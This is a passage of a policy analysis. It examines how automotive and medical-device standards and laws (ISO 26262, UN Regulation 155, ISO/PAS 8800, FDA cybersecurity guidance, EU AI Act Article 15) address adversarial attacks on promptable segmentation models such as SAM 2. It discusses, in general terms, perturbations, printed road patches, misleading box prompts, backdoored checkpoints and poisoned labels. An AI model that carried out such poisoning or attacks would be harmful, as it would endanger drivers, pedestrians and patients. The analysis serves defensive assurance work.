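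| UL 4600 | 2023 | Safety cases for autonomous vehicles | The carmaker argues that wrong masks won't cause unreasonable risk |

The UN regulations are binding in countries that apply them, while the standards are voluntary. ISO sells its standards, and the free previews contain little more than introductions and headings. A heading can show that a standard covers a topic, but not how strict the requirements are. Most public accounts of the clauses are therefore summaries by researchers.

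### Faults, bad weather and attackers

Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazard by how severe the injuries could be, how often the driving situation occurs and whether anyone could still prevent the accident. These ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, with the strictest requirements at D. If a pedestrian's segmentation mask disappears in a driverless car in town, the injury could be fatal, the situation is common and no driver can step in, so the hazard gets ASIL D. The frequency rating depends on how often cars meet pedestrians, not on how often someone attacks a car.

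ISO 21448 covers harm from a system that works as designed but isn't good enough, such as a segmenter that misses people in heavy rain. Its scope excludes cybersecurity threats. The same missing mask can fall under ISO 26262 if a chip failure caused it, ISO 21448 if rain caused it, or ISO/SAE 21434 if a perturbation someone added caused it.

ISO/SAE 21434 requires a threat analysis, in which engineers list possible attacks and rate the potential harm and feasibility of each. Feasibility can depend on the attacker's time, expertise, knowledge of the system, access and equipment. SAM 2's public weights make an attack more feasible, but getting write access to the camera feed is still difficult.

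In *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) applied both kinds of analysis to a camera system whose tasks include segmentation. The threats they assessed include a sticker that makes a vehicle look like empty road, a crafted object in the scene, and manipulated training images. They rated all three risks as high. They rated feasibility as medium for the sticker and the object, which require physical access, and high for the training images.

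These ratings are judgements, and they may understate how hard it is to reach a carmaker's private dataset. But they show that engineers can assess adversarial inputs and data poisoning with the standard's ordinary procedure. Pavlitska and colleagues left model updates and the training pipeline out of their detailed analysis, so it does not cover backdoored checkpoints.

### Approval of cybersecurity and updates

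Under Regulation 155, a carmaker needs a certified system for managing cybersecurity and a separate approval for each type of vehicle. In the EU, this has applied to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) lists threats that carmakers must consider. None of them mentions machine learning, but several resemble the attacks on promptable models.

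| Attack on the segmenter | Closest entry on the list |
|---|---|
| A false box or phrase from outside the car | 6.1, information from an untrusted source |
| A perturbation added between camera and computer | 32.1, unauthorised hardware for a "man-in-the-middle" attack |
| A printed patch on the road | 32.1, manipulation of what a sensor collects |
| A backdoored checkpoint | 27.1, software engineered to enable an attack |

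The regulation fits the printed patch least well. Its example is someone using a magnet to mislead a gearbox sensor. A patch also misleads a sensor without touching the software, but a carmaker could argue that paint on a road is not a cyber threat.

That argument would probably fail, because the regulation also requires the carmaker to assess "any other relevant risk". Published attacks on segmentation models make it hard to call this risk irrelevant. The authority must refuse approval if the carmaker did not carry out the risk assessment or did not test its security measures sufficiently.

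The listed mitigations are less useful than the list of threats. For interference with sensors (entry 16.3), the regulation prescribes security controls on systems with remote access, which would not stop a printed patch. For software manipulated before an update (12.3), it prescribes secure update procedures, which would deliver a backdoored model to the car intact. However, if a listed mitigation is not sufficient, the carmaker must find another.

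Regulation 156 covers the update process. A carmaker must protect updates against tampering, record which software each vehicle has, and check whether an update affects anything an authority has approved. This last check is difficult for a segmenter because new weights can improve average accuracy while making the model easier to attack, even if the code stays the same. The carmaker would notice only if it repeated the attack tests with the new weights.

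### Standards for AI and for safety cases

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), better known as ISO/PAS 8800, is the most specific of these documents. It covers undesired behaviour caused by poor AI output as well as by hardware and software errors. PAS stands for publicly available specification, which ISO can publish faster than a full standard. ISO has marked it for revision, and a national catalogue entry dates that stage to February 2026.

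ISO/PAS 8800 supplements ISO 26262. According to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), ISO/PAS 8800 covers the AI system and the models in it, while ISO 26262 covers the complete vehicle function, its conventional parts and any AI components that are not models. In the example car, the code that drops the oldest frame from SAM 2's memory bank would fall under ISO 26262, and the trained memory encoder that writes the entries would fall under ISO/PAS 8800. Engineers who test the code and the encoder separately could miss an attack that depends on both.

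The headings in ISO's August 2024 draft include robust learning, redundant architectures and dataset safety analysis. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) lists adversarial testing and robustness testing among the methods that ISO/PAS 8800 proposes for value alignment, which means making a system behave as people intend. Their inclusion doesn't establish that ISO requires tests with pixel perturbations. The paper is about language models in vehicles, and it finds ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 incomplete for them.

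UL 4600 addresses adversarial attacks more directly. A developer who follows it writes a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is acceptably safe, with evidence for each claim. Pavlitska and colleagues report that the standard identifies adversarial vulnerability as a challenge of neural networks and requires rigorous justification of safety claims. A safety case that relied on SAM 2's masks without discussing attacks would be incomplete. But UL 4600 is voluntary, and a carmaker that follows it could still base its discussion of attacks on weak tests.

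### Prompts, open-ended tasks and memory

Pavlitska and colleagues describe a perception system that takes in camera images and returns detected objects or a segmentation map. That description fits a conventional network, but SAM 2 also takes a prompt as input. If analysts treat a box prompt as an internal software detail in the threat analysis, they may not ask what happens when the box is wrong.

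*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) reports that ISO/PAS 8800 involves defining the boundaries and interfaces of AI components. Under the existing rules, a carmaker could therefore treat the connection between detector and segmenter as a safety-relevant interface and set a requirement for it. For example, the mask might have to keep an IoU of at least 0.7 for every box within a certain distance of the tight box. Checking only that the four coordinates lie inside the image would not be enough, because the worst boxes in the BREPS tests would pass that check.

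*Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving System* (2025) already lists adversarial prompts such as "Drive aggressively" as a risk, alongside fake sensor data. A box prompt that is slightly too wide looks less suspicious than such a command because it resembles an ordinary detector error.

Another difficulty is that promptable models have no fixed task. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) explains that ISO/PAS 8800 recommends deriving safety requirements partly from a definition of the input space, the range of inputs the system has to handle. Engineers can at least list the classes of a 19-class network, but SAM 3 accepts any short noun phrase, so nobody can list or test all its possible tasks.

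A carmaker can solve much of this problem by limiting the model to a fixed set of phrases. If there are only 20, engineers can test each one and block all others. However, the car then can't use the model to look for unexpected objects, which may be why the carmaker chose SAM 3. If a language model writes the phrases while the car is driving, engineers again face an open-ended set of phrases to test.

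Video memory complicates testing because SAM 2's mask depends on stored frames as well as the current one. Testing frame 50 with an empty memory bank gives weak evidence of how the model would segment that frame in a real drive. The test case has to include the bank's contents and how they got there. Attacks on only the prompted frame should be tested separately from attacks that start later, since AUV was effective in both cases.

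In ISO 26262, the fault-tolerant time interval is the shortest time between a fault and a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism responds. Suppose the car can tolerate one second without a pedestrian's mask. A wrong entry from an unprompted frame leaves SAM 2's memory well within that time if the masks recover, but a corrupted prompted frame stays for the whole track, which could easily last longer than a second. The carmaker could require the software to replace the prompted frame regularly, but this would help only if the new frame was clean.

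### No pass mark for robustness

ISO/PAS 8800 is unlikely to give carmakers a numerical target, such as a minimum mIoU under attack. ISO explains in the introduction that AI applications vary too much and change too fast for detailed requirements that would guarantee an acceptably low risk. Developers instead have to build an argument for their own project.

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) argues that the acceptable risk for a whole vehicle has not been converted into error rates for the AI component in Level 3 systems, although ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that it has. Level 3 systems drive themselves under certain conditions but can ask the driver to take over. Without such a conversion, nobody can say whether an mIoU of 60 under attack is good enough.

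Regulation 155 lets each approval authority set the minimum performance for each requirement. Authorities must report these minimums to each other through a shared database. This should reduce differences between countries, but it doesn't create a common minimum for adversarial robustness.

A new UN regulation on automated driving systems takes a similar approach. It requires a system to perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026). Session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describe the regulation as relying more on safety management, safety cases and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests.

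The regulation is not yet in force. The UN's vehicle forum adopted the text on 24 June 2026, and UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported this as approval of the first global rules. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the countries that apply UN vehicle regulations six months to object. If no more than a fifth of them do, the text becomes UN Regulation 185 and enters into force at the end of January 2027.

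The forum also prepared a parallel global technical regulation, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) likewise describes as built around a safety case. A draft guidance document on evidence for both texts was due before a UN working party in September 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The guidance would be a sensible place to explain what evidence a carmaker should provide about attacks.

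Relying on a single robustness score could also do harm. If the rule required an mIoU above 60 at a perturbation size of 8/255, a carmaker could pass by testing with a weak attack, and the test would not cover printed patches. A more useful rule would require testers to compute attacks against the final weights and judge what the car does. A rough mask may be harmless if the car still stops for the pedestrian, but a model with a good average score could still miss one pedestrian completely.

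### Labelling models outside the car

A SAM-type model used only to label training images is not installed in the vehicle, so the rules apply to it differently. ISO 26262 has provisions for software tools, and engineers mostly apply them to programs such as compilers and test software. The required tool confidence level (TCL) depends on whether a mistake by the tool could affect the vehicle and how likely the developers are to catch it.

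| Could a mistake affect the vehicle? | Chance of preventing or catching it | Level |
|---|---|---|
| No | – | TCL1 |
| Yes | High | TCL1 |
| Yes | Medium | TCL2 |
| Yes | Low or unknown | TCL3 |

A tool at TCL1 needs no further qualification. At the higher levels, developers need more evidence, for instance from previous use or from validating the tool for its intended purpose.

A labelling model can affect the vehicle through the networks trained on its masks, so its tool confidence level (TCL) depends on how those masks are checked. A carmaker might justify TCL1 if people carefully inspect every mask, but TCL3 seems more appropriate if they inspect only a sample, at least for rare or deliberate errors. If an attacker erased a pedestrian from 10 of 100,000 images, a random sample of 6,400, the number that Tahves and colleagues inspected, would have a 52 percent chance of missing all ten.

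The tool rules don't fit a labelling model perfectly. A compiler should always translate a program correctly, so engineers can treat a wrong result as a malfunction. SAM produces some bad masks even when it works as Meta designed it. Validation would have to establish how many errors are acceptable, for which objects and under what conditions. The carmaker should also repeat the validation after switching models, even if the new one is a "drop-in replacement" like SAM 3.1.

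ISO 26262's tool rules may not apply to labelling, because the standard was not written with training data in mind. ISO/PAS 8800 makes it more likely that they do, since it has a clause on confidence in tools that support the AI safety lifecycle. But ISO also states that ISO/PAS 8800 gives no specific guidelines for software tools that use AI methods. The document also excludes the development of AI elements outside the vehicle, although developers can use it as a reference if nothing more specific exists.

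The labels are more clearly covered, because ISO/PAS 8800 has a long clause on data, with headings for the safety analysis, verification, validation and maintenance of datasets. A carmaker therefore can't ignore bad labels just because another company's model produced them. The headings don't show whether ISO expects carmakers to look for deliberately altered labels or only for ordinary mistakes.

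Regulation 155 may offer stronger protection here. It requires a carmaker's cybersecurity management to cover the development phase and supplier risks, so an approval authority could ask how the carmaker protects a labelling contractor's server. That would cover someone tampering with the images or replacing the model, but it wouldn't ensure that the original model labels distant pedestrians well.

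### When redundancy is enough

One response to these gaps is that whole-vehicle safety standards should not depend on a particular technology. A carmaker has to show that the car stops for pedestrians, whether it detects them with SAM, another network or radar. Rules written for SAM 2's memory bank could also be outdated within a few years. On this view, the segmenter doesn't need to resist every attack if something else in the car can prevent the accident.

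ISO 26262 supports this reasoning because it lets engineers divide an ASIL D requirement between sufficiently independent parts, or assign ASIL D to one part and no safety rating to the other. If lidar and a separate emergency brake can meet the requirement alone, an attack on the segmenter doesn't have to endanger anyone. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) makes a related argument for runtime monitors, which detect when an AI component has failed and put the system into a safe state.

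The argument assumes that the two systems fail independently, which is less likely if the second system shares the segmenter's image encoder or was trained on SAM's labels. Suppose the segmenter misses 1 in 10,000 pedestrians and the lidar misses 1 in 1,000. If their errors are independent, both miss the same pedestrian once in 10 million cases. During an attack that erases every pedestrian's mask, the car depends on the lidar alone and misses 1 in 1,000, or 10,000 times as many. The lidar has to be good enough for that situation as well as for the combined average.

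Engineers can't simply multiply this higher rate by the probability of an attack, because attacks don't occur at fairly predictable rates as hardware failures do. An attacker can choose the time and place and use the same universal perturbation on many cars. It is safer to assume the attack succeeds and then check whether the remaining sensors are sufficient.

Even with two independent sensors, the carmaker must decide what the car does when they disagree. If the car brakes when either sensor reports a pedestrian, an attacker can stop it by adding a false mask. If it brakes only when both do, erasing the real mask is enough to cause a collision. A third independent source allows a majority vote. Without one, the carmaker has to decide which mistake is less dangerous, given that sudden braking on a motorway can also be dangerous.

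### The EU AI Act and vehicle approval

Pavlitska and colleagues write that the EU AI Act mandates robustness in high-risk applications such as autonomous driving. However, the Act exempts products under the EU's vehicle approval laws from most of its high-risk requirements. It affects vehicles indirectly, by amending Regulations 2018/858 and 2019/2144, the main laws on vehicle approval and general vehicle safety.

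Under these amendments, the European Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it adopts further rules on AI safety components in vehicles. Those requirements include Article 15, which covers data poisoning and adversarial examples. A carmaker therefore has no direct duty under Article 15 to test its segmenter against attacks, but future vehicle approval rules could create one. For now, Regulation 155 is the more immediate legal reason to run such tests.

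## Clinical assurance rules and promptable segmentation

The rules for pathology software depend mainly on its intended use, meaning the purpose its maker claims for it. The same fine-tuned SAM could outline nuclei for a research paper, for a hospital's own cancer test or for a commercial diagnostic product, and its maker would have different duties in each case.

| Intended use | United States | European Union |
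|---|---|---|
| Annotation tool sold for research | Outside most device rules | Outside device law |
| A laboratory's own test | Laboratory rules, no device review | Device law with an exemption from outside assessment |
| Marketed diagnostic software | Medical device, usually class II | In vitro diagnostic, class C for cancer |

### Research tools and a laboratory's own tests

In the United States, a company can sell an in vitro diagnostic product for research if the label says it is not for diagnostic procedures. The label offers little protection if the company promotes the product for diagnosis. EU law on in vitro diagnostics also excludes products intended only for research. Neither system therefore requires security testing of a plugin that outlines nuclei for a research project.

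Such a tool can still affect patients if a company uses its masks to train a diagnostic product. This use doesn't make the tool a medical device, but the product's maker is responsible for the training data. Article 10 of the EU AI Act, for example, covers the annotation and labelling of data for high-risk systems.

Hospital laboratories also develop tests for their own use. In 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued a rule to regulate these tests as medical devices, but a federal court struck it down in March 2025, and the FDA withdrew it that September. Federal laboratory rules still require US laboratories to establish the accuracy and precision of their own tests, but they can do this with ordinary slides, without testing the software against attacks. Diagnostic segmentation software that a company sells to a laboratory still counts as a medical device.

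In the EU, a hospital can make and use its own diagnostic software without approval from a notified body, which is a private organisation that assesses higher-risk devices. The hospital can't supply the software to others, and it must have a quality system and show that no equivalent product on the market meets its needs. The software must still meet the general safety requirements, including those on information security.

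The AI Act's strictest rules for medical devices apply only to those that need third-party assessment, so they probably don't cover a hospital's in-house software. A hospital team that downloads a fine-tuned checkpoint from a public site could face less outside scrutiny than a company using the same checkpoint.

### How regulators classify the software

The FDA has a class II category for whole-slide imaging systems, which create, manage and display slide images for pathologists. Class II devices must meet special controls, which are requirements specific to each type of device. A separate class II category covers software that analyses slide images and points out areas of clinical interest. The FDA created this category after authorising Paige Prostate in 2021. The program helps pathologists find prostate cancer.

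The special controls for the second category include a precision study covering variation between operators, scanners and sites. Makers must also compare how well pathologists perform with and without the software. They usually bring a new product to market by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an existing one. A program that only counts stained nuclei could fall into a different category, depending on what its maker claims it can do.

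The EU generally treats software that analyses images of human tissue as an in vitro diagnostic. Software for diagnosing or staging cancer is normally class C, the second-highest of four classes, and a notified body must assess it. Other medical image software can come under the separate medical devices regulation.

### What the FDA asks about security

The main US document is the FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), issued in February to replace a version from June 2025. Its nonbinding recommendations cover devices that contain software, whether or not they connect to a network, and expressly include those that use AI.

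Section 524B of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, however, is binding. It applies to "cyber devices", which contain software, can connect to the internet and have features that could be vulnerable to cybersecurity threats. Slide analysis software on a hospital network would probably qualify. Since March 2023, makers of these devices have had to include cybersecurity information in their applications to the FDA. Failing to maintain processes that give reasonable assurance of security is a prohibited act.

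The FDA recommends a threat model, which identifies possible attacks and countermeasures. It advises makers to regard hospital networks as hostile and to assume that an attacker can alter, drop and replay data packets. A maker therefore can't easily dismiss pixel attacks by arguing that nobody could change a slide image on its way from the archive to the software. The maker would need to protect the file, for example with a digital signature, or examine how an altered image would affect the masks.

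The FDA also wants makers to assess security risks separately from safety risks. A maker might estimate from its tests that touching nuclei merge on 2 of every 1,000 slides, but it can't estimate in the same way how often someone will tamper with a slide. Makers should therefore judge how easily an attacker could exploit a weakness. The FDA adds that if a penetration tester can exploit a weakness before release, doing so will probably become easier for attackers over the device's lifetime. The same reasoning could apply to an attack on a public SAM checkpoint, because better attack methods may appear while the product is in use.

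Makers of cyber devices must supply a software bill of materials, a list of components that includes open-source software and its dependencies. The FDA also asks how long each component's supplier will support it. An entry for SAM 2.1 would identify the base model, but an ordinary component list wouldn't necessarily show who fine-tuned it or which images they used.

Makers should also disclose all known vulnerabilities in the device and its components, including any in a US government catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited. A research paper about a universal perturbation is unlikely to lead to an entry in that catalogue. But the FDA's wording covers more than the catalogue, so a reviewer could reasonably treat a published attack on the base model as a known vulnerability and ask for a risk assessment.

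### Guidance on AI and later changes

In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, which recommends managing them over their whole lifecycle (Al-Faruque, 2025, *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*). The draft's cybersecurity section lists threats such as data poisoning and model evasion (adversarial inputs). An FDA list of planned guidance online in February 2026 still had the final version on the B-list, the lower of two priority levels.

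The FDA has finalised its guidance on change-control plans, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). Such a plan sets out which changes the manufacturer will make to an AI-enabled device and how it will assess them, as the law firm Knobbe Martens explains. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one.

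For example, a plan might let a company retrain its nucleus segmenter for a new scanner if the Dice score stays above 0.80 on a fixed set of slides. As with updates to a car's segmenter, the new weights could pass this test and still be easier to attack, so the plan should also require a minimum level of performance under attacks recomputed for each update.

Replacing SAM 2 with SAM 3 would be harder to cover with such a plan, because the change could also add phrase prompts and a presence score, and new kinds of input need their own validation.

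### The medical risk and software standards

ISO 14971 requires a device's maker to identify hazards, estimate how likely and how severe the harm could be, reduce the risks and check that the reductions work. The maker also has to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse. The standard doesn't set an acceptable level of risk, so the maker has to define its own criteria and defend them.

IEC 62304 covers the software lifecycle. It has three safety classes, ranging from A (software that can't contribute to an injury) to C (software that could contribute to death or serious injury). A segmenter that influences cancer treatment could fall into class C unless something outside the software reduces the risk.

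IEC 62304 also has rules for software of unknown provenance (SOUP). This includes generally available software that wasn't developed for a medical device, which fairly describes Meta's SAM code. At the higher safety classes, the device maker must specify what the device needs from the component and, if the supplier publishes a list of known faults, check whether any could create a hazard. These rules are harder to apply to model weights, because a fault list might include a crash when loading an image but probably not the fact that a faint pattern erases most masks.

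IEC 81001-5-1 covers security throughout the life of health software, including threat modelling, testing and updates. The FDA lists it as one framework manufacturers can use. Someone testing a slide viewer under this standard might send it damaged files to see whether it crashes. A perturbed slide is a valid file that opens normally, so the tester would also have to examine the segmentation masks.

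### Article 15 of the AI Act

The AI Act is more explicit about attacks on models. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and providers must declare accuracy levels in the instructions for use. The European Commission's *Article 15* page lists data poisoning, model poisoning and adversarial examples among the attacks providers should prevent.

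These terms cover the attacks on promptable models fairly well. Doctoring training images is data poisoning, and backdooring a base checkpoint is model poisoning, which the article defines as an attack on pre-trained components used in training. The article describes adversarial examples as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which would include a deliberately harmful box prompt as well as an altered image.

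Another paragraph covers a poor box drawn by an honest user. It requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors that arise when they interact with people or other systems, so it could also cover a detector that supplies bad boxes. A maker that tests with tight boxes could also declare an accuracy that users won't achieve.

Nolte and colleagues, in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), find shortcomings in these provisions and challenges in applying them to machine learning. Much depends on what counts as "appropriate", because the measures must suit the circumstances and risks, and Article 15 requires measures against AI-specific attacks only "where appropriate". A manufacturer could argue that a signed slide file makes adversarial training unnecessary, and for some products that would be a good argument.

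### When Article 15 will apply to devices

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation moved machinery to a list of products that the Act regulates mostly through other laws, but left medical devices and in vitro diagnostics under the Act's direct requirements. The law firm Taylor Wessing considers the question of whether AI-enabled devices can be high-risk settled. According to MedTech Europe's *AI Digital Health Newsletter* (2026), makers of these devices face parallel requirements under the AI Act and device law.

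| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The Omnibus enters into force |
| 1 August 2027 | Deadline for Commission guidelines on applying the Act alongside device law |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for Commission decisions on limiting overlapping requirements |
| 28 January 2028 | Deadline for existing device assessors to apply for designation under the Act |
| 2 August 2028 | Article 15 starts to apply to high-risk medical devices |
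| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including older ones |

A product already on the market before August 2028 generally comes under the new rules only if its design changes significantly after that date. A SAM 2-based product first sold in 2027 could therefore stay outside Article 15 for years, although device law would still apply. Replacing the base model would probably count as a significant change, while minor fine-tuning is harder to classify. The 2030 deadline could cover products for public hospitals if those hospitals count as public authorities.

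The Commission can limit AI Act requirements only where device law gives equivalent or better protection. EU device law requires information security but doesn't mention adversarial examples or poisoned models, so the part of Article 15 that covers them should be harder to set aside. Companies also can't meet that part by complying with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, because that law excludes medical devices and in vitro diagnostics.

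The timetable could change again. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would revise the device regulations and the AI Act's list of product laws. If lawmakers moved medical devices to the same list as machinery, Article 15 would no longer apply directly to those devices.

EU medical device experts and the AI Board published joint guidance in June 2025 on how the AI Act fits with medical device law. It helps manufacturers combine the documents for the two laws, but its timetable is out of date because it predates the Omnibus.

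### Do any standards turn this into a test?

European standards bodies have been preparing standards for the AI Act, including prEN 18282, a draft on AI cybersecurity. Once the EU officially references a harmonised standard, makers that follow it can presume that their products meet the requirements it covers. The EU cites delays in these standards as one reason for the Omnibus. It also tells the Commission to request standards that help companies comply with both the AI Act and the law for their type of product.

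In 2025, the European standards organisation ETSI published baseline security requirements for AI as TS 104 223. They cover the whole life of a system and apply to many kinds of AI, so they don't specify how to attack a segmentation model. ISO/IEC 24029-2 describes formal methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks. It can help a maker choose a method, but it doesn't set how accurate a nucleus segmenter must remain.

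General requirements can fall far short of a usable test. *Article 15*, a checklist by the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, includes a yes/no item on whether the company has completed and recorded robustness tests under difficult or imperfect conditions. A company could tick this item after testing only blurred slides, with no adversarial perturbations. It could also tick it after a test in which a strong adaptive attack erased every mask, because the item doesn't depend on the results.

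A notified body can ask for better evidence. The Omnibus introduces a competence category for assessors of image and video AI, but the category is broad. An assessor could know image classifiers well and still overlook the difference between an attack on a single click prompt and an attack on the image features that the model uses for every prompt.

### How much is really missing

Some existing rules apply to promptable models, even though these models lack standards of their own. The FDA's precision study for slide analysis software includes variation between operators. If operators draw boxes as part of normal use, the maker has a strong reason to measure how much those boxes change the masks.

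The special controls don't specify how many people to test or how to search for unusually harmful boxes. If 1 user in 20 habitually draws boxes that give poor masks, a study with three operators has an 86 percent chance of including none of them. With 20 operators, the chance is still 36 percent. A search like the one in BREPS could find bad boxes that a small study misses, but it should only supplement testing with real users.

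SAM's ability to segment almost anything is less of a problem because regulators assess a product for its intended use. A company can limit its claim to outlining nuclei in stained breast tissue and validate the product for that use, without validating it on every object in Meta's training data. It can also block text prompts for other structures and reject slides with the wrong stain. If the software accepts free clicks, users may still try it on glands or blood vessels, so the company should treat this as foreseeable misuse.

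Third-party weights are harder to assure. US quality rules require makers to ensure that suppliers meet their requirements, but a company that downloads SAM has no special agreement with Meta. In the EU, the AI Act requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and its component suppliers that specifies the information and technical access the provider needs. The Act exempts suppliers that publish components under a free and open-source licence, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model.

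SAM is probably not a general-purpose model in the legal sense, since it produces masks rather than text or images. If it isn't, the supplier of an open-source version doesn't owe a device maker such an agreement. The maker remains responsible for the finished product and needs to obtain the missing evidence itself. A stricter documentation rule would not fully solve this, since documents can't reveal a hidden backdoor.

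None of these rules appears to specify how much accuracy a segmenter may lose under attack. This omission is reasonable because the clinical effect depends on which nuclei the segmenter misses, as in the earlier protein stain example.

A maker could therefore set its limit in clinical terms, such as requiring that an attack at 8/255 change the reported percentage of positive nuclei by no more than 2 points. The 4.5-point drop in that example would exceed this limit. The maker would have to explain why 2 points is safe near the treatment threshold and why 8/255 is a realistic budget. It would also need to test attacks designed to bias the percentage, since testing only attacks designed to lower Dice could miss the worst case.

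### Risk management and the pathologist's review

One objection to new rules is that risk management already requires a maker to answer these questions. This is largely right, because a maker that knows about published attacks on its base model can't ignore them just because the FDA or ISO hasn't written a test for them.

But two makers could interpret the same duty very differently. One might attack the finished product with knowledge of all its defences, while the other might add random noise and report that the masks barely changed. Both could call this robustness testing. Guidance could reduce the difference without setting a universal pass mark, for instance by asking makers to report the attacker's access, the perturbation budget, the prompts, and whether the attack adapts to the defences.

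Another argument for the current rules is that a pathologist reviews the result. This is a real safeguard when the software draws a tumour boundary that the pathologist can compare with the tissue, but it is weaker when the software reports only a percentage. Checking 100,000 nucleus outlines at one second each would take about 28 hours, so nobody will check them all.

If a maker relies on the pathologist to catch errors, ISO 14971 requires the maker to verify that this works. The maker could give pathologists a mix of results from normal and altered slides, without revealing which are which, and record how many wrong results they correct. The results from altered slides should include small, selective errors as well as blank masks. A study that uses only unaltered slides can show that the software helps pathologists in ordinary work, but it gives little evidence that they would notice an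 attack.
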